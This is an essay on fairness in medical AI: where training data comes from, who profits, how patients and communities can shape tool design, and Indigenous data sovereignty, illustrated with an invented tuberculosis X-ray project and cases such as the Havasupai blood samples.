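Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, identified 7,314 clinical AI papers from 2019 and checked a sample of 600 by hand for the source of their data. Of the databases they could trace, 40.8% came from the United States and 13.7% from China. The same two countries had the most authors, with 24.0% in China and 18.4% in the United States. Celi and colleagues acknowledge that they judged nationality by employer, which would make their own team wholly American, although its members came from countries including the Philippines, France and Australia.

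Later counts of medical images show a similar pattern. Developers often test their methods in public competitions and reuse the competition data for years. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks set between 2018 and 2023, of which 70% used American data and 1.0% used African data. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025) reports that about three quarters of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe, and that most of Africa and South Asia supply none. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology* (2026) finds that collections of skin images come almost entirely from North America, western Europe and Australia. It notes that other writers call this bias itself a form of "data colonialism".

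The poorest countries are nearly as underrepresented in studies that test finished tools on patients. *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective* (Yang, Nair and colleagues, 2024) identifies 159 studies of AI in clinical use. Of these, 74% were in high-income countries and only one, in Mozambique, was in a low-income country. Of the 8,532 registered trials in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 2.2% are in Africa and 1.0% are in South Asia.

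On this evidence, data from the poorest patients is more often missing from medical AI than extracted for it. The documented cases of extraction mostly involve a few kinds of data and a few diseases. For example, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia account for more than 80% of newborn deaths, so a developer who wants to predict these deaths has a strong reason to seek records there. Companies can also record voices cheaply on ordinary phones. By contrast, collecting CT scans requires expensive scanners and a digital archive, which many poor hospitals lack. These explanations are plausible, though nobody seems to have tested them.

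Tuberculosis has features of both groups. The disease is common in poorer countries, and chest X-rays are among the cheaper scans, so a company has good reason to collect images there, as the invented company does. But some countries supply much more data than others. *AI/ML-based prediction of TB treatment failure* covers 34 studies that used AI to predict treatment failure. Ten were from China and five from India, and many of the countries with the most tuberculosis had none.

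These counts of missing countries are all limited by their reliance on public datasets, published papers and trial registers. A list of public datasets would not include Company A's 50,000 Indian participants or a hospital archive that a company licensed privately. The evidence that poor countries are missing therefore comes mainly from what researchers publish, while some of the best evidence of mining comes from companies that publish little. Private collection could be much larger than the reviews suggest, or it could be small.

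A health ministry needs to know whether its country's data is missing from the datasets or already being copied by companies, because the two problems need different remedies. If the data is missing, the country may need scanners, digital archives and paid staff before anyone can train a tool that works on its patients. If companies are copying its records, the ministry needs to find out who holds them and on what terms. Many countries will have both problems, for example when foreign companies record citizens' voices but nobody collects their scans.

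### Where the money goes

No published study appears to have traced the money from a patient's data to the sale of a medical AI product. None of the 81 studies that Cleland and colleagues reviewed reported what the software cost. The reviewers searched the developers' websites and found a price for only one product, Cybersight, which the charity Orbis gives away in lower-income countries. At least nine of the 31 studies that tested a named or attributable tool on new patients were funded by the tool's developer.

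Google funded all its published studies of eye disease software in Thailand and India, and most of the authors were its employees or consultants. As of 2023, Cleland and colleagues found no indication in any of the publications that the system was, or would be, available for clinical use. Readers could not tell from the publications whether patients had helped to develop a valuable product or one that never earned anything. The reviewers asked Google to be more open about access.

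The voice study comes closer to showing who gains, but Yuhan and colleagues did not report revenue by country, contract prices, or who owned shares. Seven of the eleven companies had made commercial products from their research data, and three more were working on them. One company had stopped operating after it failed to raise money, while it still held voice recordings of psychiatric patients. None of the interviewees described a plan for the data if their company closed.

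A proper audit of the money would record payments in both directions over several years. In the earlier invented example, the hospitals gained $20,000 from selling the X-rays. If the company later charges them $40,000 a year for the finished tool, that gain is gone after six months, and from then on they have paid the company more than they received. The tool may still be worth the price if it finds tuberculosis that the hospitals would have missed, so the audit also has to record how many patients the tool helps and what the hospitals would have spent without it.

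An auditor of a single project needs to know the sums paid to hospitals and annotators, the countries where the company pays its engineers and its taxes, its income from each country, and the price it charges the country that supplied the data. To audit a whole field, someone would have to gather these figures from many companies, including those that would prefer not to give them. Outsiders have little power to make companies disclose the figures, but a ministry or hospital can make yearly disclosure a condition of access to its images.

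## Bringing patients and communities into the design

An audit can show that a company built its tool for machines that the hospitals supplying the images do not own, but by then the mistake is expensive to fix. A nurse at one of those hospitals could have pointed it out in the first week if asked.

Community engagement means working with the people a project affects on its aims, design and conduct. A closely related practice in Britain is called patient and public involvement. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a government funder, defines it as research that members of the public do themselves or work on alongside researchers. Studying people, or doing research on their behalf, does not count. Under this definition, a patient is involved when she has some say over what a model is for or how it works, not merely when her X-ray is used to train it.

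Lang, King and colleagues (2022), in *How common is patient and public involvement (PPI)?*, note that supporters defend involvement on moral grounds, because it makes research more democratic, and on practical grounds, because it makes research better. A project can achieve one of these aims without the other, for example if its team treats people as equals in a meeting but doesn't change the model.

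### Decisions that outsiders can change

Patients can help choose the problem a model addresses, which is the first step in developing it. AI-Multiply, an NIHR-funded project at Queen Mary University of London and Newcastle University, applies AI to the health records of people who have several long-term conditions and take many medicines. It has two patient groups, one run from Newcastle with about 30 members across the UK, and one of 22 people in Tower Hamlets, a poor borough of East London. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, compared what the Newcastle group and the researchers wanted the models to predict. The researchers had hospital readmission and death in mind. The patients asked about quality of life, independence and periods of wellness, and some were uneasy about a tool that predicted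 death. Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, report that the Tower Hamlets group also asked for predictions of good health.

The request had little effect at first, because health records contain no measure of wellness. The project had consulted 42 people while preparing its bid, but the funder's call had already fixed the subject. Researchers must also apply for health records before a project begins, which can take years, so the choice of problem is open only until somebody requests the data. In the invented X-ray project, people who have had tuberculosis might ask for a tool that can tell old scars from active disease, because a tool that can't would keep sending them for tests. The company would then need to request X-rays of people with old scars and their later test results.

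Patients can also change which data a model uses and what its labels mean. AI-Multiply's organisers noticed that junior researchers made most of these everyday decisions, so in May 2024 they started twice-monthly online sessions where the Newcastle group questioned the researchers about unfinished work. *Targeting everyday decision makers in research* (Reynolds, Mountain and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. One researcher added lifestyle factors, especially smoking and heavy drinking, to a model. Another changed an analysis of chronic kidney disease after patients discussed the difference between ageing and diseased kidneys. That distinction affects who counts as ill, and so what the model learns to find. A third had taken the definition of multiple illness from the project's clinicians and could not change it when a patient questioned it. In the X-ray project, the equivalent decision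 is whether "tuberculosis" means a radiologist's opinion or a positive laboratory test.

Every screening tool also needs a cut-off, the score above which it flags a patient. Suppose that the X-ray tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. At a low cut-off it flags 95 of the 100, along with 1,980 of the 9,900 people without the disease. At a higher cut-off it flags 85 of the 100 and 792 of the others. The low cut-off finds ten more cases and causes 1,188 more false alarms, or about 119 for each extra case.

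Accuracy figures cannot settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case of tuberculosis. A false alarm may cost someone a day's wages and a bus fare and expose them to gossip, while someone whose case is missed may infect their family. Suppose a group of patients decides that one missed case is as bad as *r* false alarms. For a person whose chance of having tuberculosis is *p*, the expected harm of not flagging is *rp* and the expected harm of flagging is 1 − *p*. The tool should therefore flag everyone whose chance is above 1/(1 + *r*), which is 2% if *r* is 49 and 1% if *r* is 99. Patients can debate *r* without knowing how the model works, and the developer can change the cut-off without retraining the model.

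*Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and found that 93% did not report or discuss the cost or consequences of errors.

Patients argued over a comparable trade-off when the US redesigned its formula for allocating donor kidneys, as David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant was likely to give them. This would have gained more years in total but moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients and others objected during roughly a decade of hearings, published simulations and written comments, and the planners dropped it. Under the formula that took effect in December 2014, the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of patients likely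 to live longest after a transplant. For most other kidneys, waiting time counts heavily. It now runs from the start of dialysis, which helped patients whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list, many of them Black.

Remfry and colleagues cite this as a case in which patients influenced moral trade-offs. Officials' concern that the early proposal discriminated by age also had an influence. The formula was easier to discuss than most AI because anyone could read its rules and simulate changes to them. A model that analyses X-rays has no such readable rules, but people can debate its cut-off in the same way.

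Patients and community members can change how developers evaluate a model. At one AI-Multiply session, a patient asked why a new model would be better than the risk scores doctors already use, and the researcher added those scores as a baseline. The Tower Hamlets group worried about fairness to ethnic minorities, and the researchers plan to report accuracy separately by ethnic group, sex and level of deprivation. Patients in the X-ray project could ask for separate results for the old machines in district clinics.

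The last decision is whether to release the tool, and on what conditions. AI-Multiply's researchers were still building models when they wrote these accounts, so there is little evidence from that project on release. Some patients in Tower Hamlets, though, feared that AI would replace family doctors, whom they already struggled to see. In the X-ray project, patients might insist that no clinic use the tool until the clinic has enough laboratory tests and drugs for the people flagged. Whether a community may refuse a project outright is more a question of permission than of design.

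Even clinicians seldom influence every stage of design. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 projects that consulted or worked with hospital staff. Doctors took part in nearly all of them and nurses in many. Staff mostly helped to define requirements, fit the model to clinical routines and design the screens, though in several projects they also influenced the choice or labelling of data. The project reports rarely discussed fairness or bias.

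### Finding a project's level

"Involvement" can mean anything from being given a leaflet to having a vote, so writers on the subject rank its forms on a ladder, an idea that goes back to Sherry Arnstein's work on citizen participation. *Patient Bridge Role* (Summers, Farmer and colleagues, 2025) uses a British version with seven levels. The table applies this version to the invented X-ray project and suggests evidence that would place the project at each level. "Engagement" is a middle level here, so its meaning is narrower than in "community engagement".

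| Level | What the company does in the invented project | What an outsider would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Gives patients information and disregards their views | No way to comment |
| Educating | Teaches patients how the tool works | Training material, with no decisions on the agenda |
| Informing | Tells patients what it has decided and why | Notices dated after the decisions |
| Consultation | Asks for views on the cut-off, and may ignore them | Comments in the minutes, but no change that follows from them |
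| Engagement | Lets patients' views change some decisions | At least one decision that differs from the original plan |
| Codesign | Designs the tool with patients, who then leave | Patients at design meetings but not at testing or release |
| Coproduction | Shares strategic decisions with patients from start to finish | Patients with votes, through to release |

A project can reach different levels of participation at different stages. The Newcastle group reached the engagement level on data and on judging results, because its members changed both. It got little further than consultation on the choice of problem. The Tower Hamlets researchers mostly describe what they will do with their group's ideas, so it is too early to place that work much above consultation.

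*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) proposes a shorter ladder. People must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have agency, meaning the capacity to shape what comes of their participation. The same project can rank differently on the two ladders. If an ethics committee waives consent for old X-rays and a patients' panel then shares in every decision, the project reaches the top of the British ladder. On the shorter ladder, the people whose X-rays the company used never got past the bottom rung, because nobody asked for their consent, even if the panel represented them well.

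The most practical way to judge how much patients influenced a project is to keep a record of what changed. Smith, Keast and colleagues (2025), in *A novel framework for operationalising patient and public involvement*, did this while preparing a grant application for an AI tool that would prescribe exercise to people with chronic illness. For every suggestion, they wrote down the original plan, the patient's comment, the revision, and the reason for adopting or modifying the suggestion. Seven people attended the opening workshop. One of their objections was that the plan relied on health coaches, whom many family practices do not have. The record took little effort to keep, and an ethics committee could read it in ten minutes. Its weakness is that researchers kept it, so the patients should check the entries.

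### Getting useful answers from people

Thompson and colleagues count more than 500 toolkits for involving the public in research, and conclude that most of AI-Multiply's problems came from neglecting old advice on time, clarity and feedback. In one of the hour-long sessions with junior researchers, a doctor studying AI for psoriasis, a skin disease, asked the group for general opinions. The patients then asked about psoriasis for more than 40 minutes, and she never got past the slide with her research question. The session did not immediately change her methods. About 19 patients attended a typical session, and some said they kept quiet because others seemed to know more. The organisers later capped attendance at ten.

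Still, eight of the eleven junior researchers who completed a survey said the sessions would "definitely" influence their work. This evidence comes from people inside the project, several of whom designed the sessions, and it does not show that the resulting models are better for patients. Thompson and colleagues call the sessions' effect on research impact an open question.

Accounts of the same project can also differ. AI-Multiply had two experienced contributors take turns attending the weekly data meetings to give patients a voice in technical discussions. Thompson and colleagues call the arrangement "sustainable and effective", but Reynolds and colleagues report a contributor's complaint that the meetings generally had no agenda in advance, so the two could not tell which ones mattered.

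Another British programme, on cancer diagnosis, tried to avoid this by giving each strand of research a named patient, called a Patient Bridge, who carries questions between the scientists and a patients' panel. According to Summers and colleagues, the scientists were at first unsure when to contact these patients, and the panel felt left out. The patients and the programme's involvement lead then drew a comic strip showing how the role should work, and wrote a job description with the scientists. Both sides reported that working together became easier.

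The Newcastle group drew on existing research networks, and most of its members had experience of research involvement. The Tower Hamlets work aimed to reach people those networks miss. A local charity, Social Action for Health, invited 22 people through its English classes, parenting groups and men's mental health groups. None had done this kind of work before, and six spoke no English. In July 2023 they attended six two-hour workshops with an interpreter and an artist. They drew their illnesses on outlines of a body, made collages about their medicines, and worked in clay.

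In one workshop, participants typed requests into DALL-E 2, an image generator. It often drew white people in Western styles, and it failed to reproduce the style of the Bangladeshi painter Shahabuddin. Many in the group had assumed that AI was highly accurate, and the pictures let them see bias firsthand. The method was limited because some people were uncomfortable with laptops and the researchers had chosen the activities themselves.

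Nobody dropped out of the group. Its priorities included poor-quality housing, the difficulty of getting a doctor's appointment, and the care of people who speak English as a second language or not at all. Health records contain little information about housing, so Remfry and colleagues suggest linking them to figures on housing quality in each local area from the English Housing Survey.

Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence*, recommend setting up an advisory group of patients and teaching them about AI by walking them through the building of a model, starting with a simple one. Remfry and colleagues report that in one project on severe mental illness, patients' input led the researchers to focus on AI whose results can be explained.

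### How often it happens

Most health research involves no patients in its design or conduct. Lang and colleagues examined all 3,000 research papers that the medical journal *BMJ Open* published in 2020. The journal requires authors to say whether they involved patients or the public, and only 618 papers (20.6%) reported any involvement. The count was generous, since involving one patient at one stage was enough and nobody checked the authors' statements. The rate was 44.5% for papers from the UK, 8.0% for Africa and West Asia, and 3.4% for China. Funders' rules may explain part of the difference. Among UK papers, 59.9% of those with NIHR funding reported involvement, compared with 31.3% of the rest.

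There does not seem to be a reliable estimate of how common community involvement is in health AI as a whole. The nearest attempt, *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024), searched medical databases up to January 2023 and found community involvement in 21 of about 10,880 articles on health AI, or 0.2%. The search is likely to have left out some projects, because it looked for words such as "community" or "rural" and would miss a paper that mentioned only "patient involvement" or "co-design". It also included studies that hardly count, because Loftus and colleagues define "community" as places outside academic hospitals, and 20 of the 21 studies only took data from such places. One of them analysed 158,714 Twitter posts by American public health-insurance agencies and the organisations that manage their care. Only the remaining study, of a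 program that detects likely child abuse from medical notes, brought in community members, who were local paediatricians and child protection staff.

Smaller reviews that check each paper against a reporting checklist are more informative. Smiley and colleagues found no patient or public involvement in 45 cancer studies published in 2024 and early 2025. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* found it in one of 13 studies of lung disease, and in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, eight of nine studies did not mention it. Across the three reviews, at most two of 67 studies reported involvement. China produced 27 of the 45 cancer studies, and few of the Chinese papers in *BMJ Open* reported involvement either, so the low rate may not be entirely due to AI. Papers may also leave out involvement that did take place.

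Reporting rules on patient and public involvement are getting stricter. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist of 34 items that the protocol of a randomised trial should cover. Under item 11, the protocol should give details of, or plans for, patient or public involvement in the trial's design, conduct and reporting. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide for trial results, adds that authors who did not involve patients or the public should say so and explain why. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which covers papers that develop or test a prediction model, also has an item on involvement.

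These rules are about description, and SPIRIT says it is not intended to prescribe how anyone should run a trial. A protocol can therefore meet item 11 by honestly describing very little involvement. SPIRIT would also apply to the X-ray company only if the company tested its tool in a randomised trial, after it had settled the problem, the data and probably the cut-off. An ethics committee that wants involvement earlier has to ask for it when the company applies for the images.

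### Finding a community when the data are old

AI-Multiply could invite people from Tower Hamlets because it knew roughly whose records it held and could reach them through a charity. *Community engagement for artificial intelligence health research in Africa* (Nankya, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is often harder in African projects. Researchers who reuse existing data may never meet a patient, and a model may draw on clinics, government databases and social media at once, so there is no obvious community to engage. Some data also comes with its own rules. African genomics researchers, for example, have written engagement guidelines that an AI developer reusing their data has probably never heard of.

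Foreign funding also makes it harder for communities to shape a project. Funders and universities in rich countries have driven much of the health research in Africa, and they often have more AI expertise than their African partners. By the time a village or patients' group hears of a project, someone abroad may have already chosen the disease and the kind of tool. Rural communities may also have had little contact with AI. Developers who rely on formal records will miss many women, since 92% of women's employment in sub-Saharan Africa is informal.

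Nankya and colleagues want researchers to involve communities from the start, to consult people more than they educate them, and to include women and young people. They also want project budgets to cover local technical skills. They base their argument on principles and other people's research, and describe no project in which an African community changed a model. They cite a review of 12 health chatbots tested in Africa. The chatbots increased vaccine acceptance and HIV testing but worked in few languages. Local people could have influenced the choice of languages.

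A community's role in medical AI can be limited to supplying data, as in a Ghanaian project reviewed by Loftus and colleagues. Researchers built a model to detect type 2 diabetes using data from 219 patients and 219 healthy people, and recruited the healthy group in three local suburbs. The model was 87% accurate. Loftus and colleagues record no community members taking part in the design, so no change to the model can be traced to the community.

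Current tuberculosis patients at the same hospitals are the obvious group for the X-ray company to start with, alongside the radiographers who would run the tool. The company need not trace the patients in its archive, because today's patients live in much the same places and use the same clinics, and the tool will be used on people like them. Agendas set abroad are harder to deal with. A ministry can help by publishing its own priorities before any company approaches it, so that local people are not just reacting to someone else's plan.

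### Participation-washing

If the company holds one workshop, changes nothing, and advertises its tool as co-designed with patients, critics would call this participation-washing. Ajmani and colleagues apply the term to superficial engagement, and cite a review in which Corbett and colleagues found numerous AI projects whose researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Rambach and colleagues warn that developers can use feedback to justify decisions they have already made. Sloane and colleagues add that involvement can itself be extractive, since people give their time and knowledge to a product that others will own. Paying participants answers only part of this objection, because others would still own the product.

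People can benefit from taking part even if the model stays the same. Remfry and colleagues treat involvement as a democratic right, and the participants in Tower Hamlets made friends, learned about AI and showed their work at an exhibition with more than 80 visitors. These are good reasons to hold workshops, but they don't justify calling the resulting model co-designed.

Defenders can also say that weak involvement sometimes becomes stronger. Some AI-Multiply researchers were wary of having patients in data meetings, but the project later invited the same patients to comment on papers and help write them. The evidence comes from people who stayed, and some of the Newcastle group left. Even so, an auditor would have been wrong to condemn the project after its first awkward meetings.

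Another reply is that some suggestions cannot be carried out. AI-Multiply developed a traffic-light system to show which of the patients' ideas the data could support, and giving patients an honest reason for rejecting an idea does not make their involvement a pretence. But the limits of the data result from earlier choices. If the company says that scars cannot be told apart from active disease in its images, patients should ask who chose the images and whether the company could still request others.

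Reviewers checking for participation-washing can start by comparing dates. If the company signed off the design in March and first met patients in June, the patients cannot have shaped it. Reviewers can then check the record of changes for suggestions that the team rejected. It is suspicious if the team accepted every suggestion and none took much money or work to adopt. Reviewers can also talk to the patients, including any who left the project, without the researchers present.

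Satisfaction scores are a poor guide to whether patients' input changed anything. The Newcastle group mostly rated its involvement highly, but in the same surveys one member felt that the researchers were willing to listen and was unsure whether they had used anything they heard. Some of the voice companies also described structured work with patients, but outsiders can't tell what that work changed without a record of the changes.

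## Asking a community for permission

A patients' panel can improve a tool, but it seldom has the power to stop a project or forbid a later use of the data. Some communities, most of them Indigenous, claim that power. They hold that researchers need the agreement of the community as a whole, whether or not each patient consents.

### What a signature leaves out

A patient who understands a project and freely agrees to it has given valid consent, but only for herself. Imagine a minority people of 10,000, of whom 2,000 let a company use their chest X-rays. The company reports that one in five has scars from old tuberculosis, compared with one in twenty elsewhere in the country. An employer who reads this may turn away applicants from that people, including the 8,000 who shared nothing. Removing names from the X-rays does not protect them, because the employer needs to know only who belongs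 to the group. A model can cause similar harm without a published report, because if its inputs include a patient's district or language, it may raise the score of everyone from that people.

Genetic data exposes other people more directly, since one person's DNA reveals a good deal about their parents, siblings and children. Findings can also hurt a group by contradicting what its members believe about themselves. Nankya and colleagues argue that because AI draws on data from many people, much of the harm may fall on groups, so communities as well as individuals need a part in the research. Several experts interviewed by Oguine and colleagues described privacy as something people hold in common.

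### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. The Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) gives the fullest account of their dispute with Arizona State University. The judges took most of the facts from an independent investigator's report and, as the law required at that stage, read them in the tribe's favour.

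In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist who had worked there since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the tribe probably would not be interested, but did not rule it out. Markow almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe, and won it. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Burger, 2009) reports that the researchers met the tribal council several times and allegedly never disclosed any plan beyond diabetes.

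More than 200 people gave blood between 1990 and 1992, and in return the university let 15 members attend some summer courses free. By November 1991 Markow had reported that the donors' genes varied too little to explain who got diabetes. But researchers at several institutions kept using the samples and produced at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some of this work concerned schizophrenia, inbreeding, and the migration of ancient peoples from Asia to North America, though the Havasupai believe their people originated in the canyon.

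Martin learned of the later studies in 2002 and complained to the university. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, asked at a student's dissertation defence how the researchers had obtained the donors' permission, and got no clear answer. In May the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation. Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004, and the tribe sued separately two weeks later. The tribe had offered to settle for $50 million and the members for $10 million. A trial court threw out both cases because the lawyers' letters had not explained how the sums were calculated, but an appeal court reversed the decision in November 2008.

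The two sides settled in April 2010. The joint announcement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) lists an apology, the return of the blood samples, payment to 41 members, and scholarships at the state's three universities. The university also agreed to help the tribe look for outside money for a clinic and a high school. The payment totaled $700,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). Equal shares would have been about $17,000 each, less than half of the $45,000 per person that the members' lawyers had first requested.

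Markow denied wrongdoing, and no trial settled how much the donors had agreed to. In its banishment order, the tribe objected to research unrelated to diabetes "or any other medical disorder". Schizophrenia research arguably falls outside that objection, because schizophrenia is a medical disorder, but migration research does not. Even if every donor had signed a form that clearly allowed migration studies, the findings would still have challenged the beliefs of hundreds of people who gave no blood. The members' lawyers wrote that many of their clients had also become afraid to visit the health clinic or give blood for a diagnosis.

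### Rules that communities have written

Indigenous data sovereignty is the authority of an Indigenous people to decide how others collect, hold and use data about its members. Several peoples have turned this authority into rules that researchers can follow.

First Nations in Canada wrote the OCAP principles in 1998, during work on a health survey. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* defines the four principles. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns her own. Control covers every stage of research, from planning to managing the results. Access gives First Nations the right to see data about themselves, no matter who holds it. Possession means physical custody, which allows a community to enforce the other three principles. For X-rays, that could mean keeping the files on a server the community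 runs.

No Canadian law recognised community ownership of information, so First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up review committees and signed data-sharing agreements. The Centre also trademarked the name OCAP after finding that researchers had misrepresented the principles. OCAP belongs only to First Nations, so a company cannot honestly call a project with any other community "OCAP-compliant".

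The CARE principles cover Indigenous peoples everywhere. An international group drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018 in response to the open data movement, which focuses mostly on making data easy to find and reuse. In the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019), collective benefit means that Indigenous communities should share fairly in any value that others create from their data. Authority to control means that they decide how those data are used. Responsibility requires the people handling the data to show how their work supports the community, and ethics requires them to put its rights and wellbeing first throughout.

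The CARE principles have no enforcement body. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) says that CARE is a minimum and that a community's own rules, where they exist, come first. The paper also applies the principles to data collected in the past, so old hospital archives are not exempt.

San communities in South Africa published the San Code of Research Ethics in 2017. Under the code, researchers are expected to show respect, honesty, fairness and care, and to submit each proposal to the San's own representatives for approval. Like CARE, the code is not a law, so the San can enforce it mainly by refusing to work with researchers who ignore it.

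Tribal research review boards in the United States have more power, because tribes are self-governing and can keep researchers off their land. An ordinary ethics committee looks mainly at risks to each participant, while a tribal board can also refuse a study that would harm the tribe. Getting approval can take a lot of work. For the survey *Diné traditional medicine use and wellbeing among navajo adults*, the researchers first obtained resolutions from two regional councils, 16 local chapters and an association of traditional healers. The Navajo Nation's board then approved the study in March 2021. Three years later the researchers sent their draft paper to the board, which took eight months to clear it.

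The clearest licence written for AI comes from Te Hiku Media, a charity that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It built speech recognition software from about 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that everyone who contributed gave consent and still owns their material. The charity's licences are named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship.

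Anyone who wants access to the software must sign a binding agreement. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the forbidden uses, which include surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori language. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* protects the recordings, the models trained on them and the tools made from those models. Users who submit their own recordings remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may learn from them. The terms for the Hanoi X-rays, by contrast, do not stop users from releasing their models.

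A licence binds only the people who accept it. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) object to a speech model that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio taken from the web. Te Hiku can refuse to give OpenAI its archive, but it cannot use its licence to control recordings that others have put online. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Once data is out of its control, a community may be able to do little more than demand deletion. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project did this when it found its material in AI repositories.

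### Where health AI has used them

Ports, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning to predict dementia for American Indian and Alaska native peoples*, used the records of more than 640,000 people who use the Indian Health Service and tribal clinics. They trained models on 17,398 patients aged 65 or over to predict who would develop dementia within two years. The best models scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only age. The Service's review board waived documented individual consent because obtaining it was impractical. The project still sought approval from tribal review boards, councils and other authorities, and this approval largely took the place of patients' signatures. Tribal rules also keep the records from wide circulation.

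An Australian project obtained both individual and community permission. Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, modelled psychological distress in 288 Aboriginal mothers. Each mother had agreed through an app to share her answers, and the Western Australian Aboriginal Health Ethics Committee approved the study. To enlarge the small training set, the team generated synthetic records of invented mothers who resemble the real ones. No patient can object to the use of a synthetic record as her own, but the record still describes the group. Wang and colleagues conclude that such data still needs Aboriginal oversight.

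In Alaska, the communities run the health system that supplies the data. *Community-engaged artificial intelligence* (Rice, Rasmus and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to build a tool that helps decide which patients in villages without roads need an air ambulance. A community advisory board helps to interpret the results, and a follow-up grant will create a body within the tribal health system to advise on AI. The model was unfinished when the paper was written, so the project is an example of how to organise permission but does not yet show whether patients do better.

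### Getting permission, step by step

Suppose that 30,000 of the 200,000 X-rays in the invented tuberculosis project come from two hospitals that mainly serve a minority people with an elected council. Owning the hospitals does not entitle the ministry to speak for that people. The company should ask local institutions which body decides, and should expect there to be several. Communities can also delegate the job. The Sioux Lookout First Nations Health Authority, for example, looks after data for 33 First Nations, according to Windspeaker's *Data access delayed or denied has serious implications for First Nations*.

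The company then presents the whole project, including any parts it would prefer to disclose later. The Havasupai council heard about diabetes research while Markow was seeking money to study schizophrenia. As a simple safeguard, the company can give the council the same documents it gives its funders. If those documents describe a product for screening migrants in rich countries, the council will find out before it decides.

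The agreement should name the diseases the tool may look for, the permitted buyers, and anyone who may receive copies. It should extend these limits to the trained model, as Te Hiku does. It should also cover publication. *Retention in Opioid Agonist Therapy Among First Nations People*, a study led by the Chiefs of Ontario, makes no comparison with other people in the province because its First Nations steering committee advised against one. The omission deprived health planners of a figure they might have wanted, but it also made it harder for readers to rank First Nations patients against everyone else. A council may reasonably ask to check how a paper describes its people, but the agreement should set a deadline for that review and not let anyone suppress evidence that the tool is unsafe.

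The terms must then stay attached to the data. Kukutai describes digital labels that show users which community a dataset came from, whether conditions apply, and whether the community is open to commercial use. Three Māori tribes have attached them to a national biodiversity database. These labels only give notice, so the company's contract has to make the terms binding. *Development of a Blockchain-Based Platform to Enable Indigenous Data Sovereignty* describes a prototype that goes further by writing a community's conditions into the software that handles the data.

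If the company de-identifies the files by deleting the hospitals' names, nobody can tell which 30,000 images the council's terms govern, so the terms can't be enforced. The hospitals could prevent this by replacing each name with a code and keeping the key themselves.

When the company wants to use the images for something else, such as detecting lung cancer, it goes back to the council for permission. The council should know before signing that it cannot withdraw the images from a model already trained on them.

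### Objections to collective permission

Leaders do not always represent their people, and many groups have no recognised leaders at all. OCAP does not cover the Métis, for instance, and *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* sets out separate principles for them. People who have moved to cities may not be represented by any council. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* recommends agreements that would let urban Indigenous organisations or community advisory boards oversee research outside tribal land. In Toronto, a planned data cooperative would serve residents from many nations, according to King's College London's *Community case study deep dive Indigenous Health Data Cooperative*. These arrangements are new. Uncertainty about who represents a community does not justify skipping consultation, but it does give researchers good reason to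 ask for evidence of a mandate, such as a public resolution.

Members may also disagree with their leaders. Even in the Havasupai dispute, where leaders and members wanted much the same thing, a federal court refused to let the tribe sue on its members' behalf. The settlement paid the 41 individuals who sued, although more than 200 had given blood. A sensible rule is that a council's approval never overrides a patient's refusal.

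The reverse case, in which a competent adult wants to share her own X-ray after the council has said no, is harder. Genome Canada's *Data from Indigenous Peoples in the Canadian Precision Health Initiative* offers Indigenous participants four options for sharing, one of which keeps their data with the local research team. A company could likewise accept her image while agreeing not to publish results about her people or use group membership as an input. These limits protect the group fairly well when the data are X-rays, but less well when they are DNA, which reveals facts about relatives regardless of what the company publishes.

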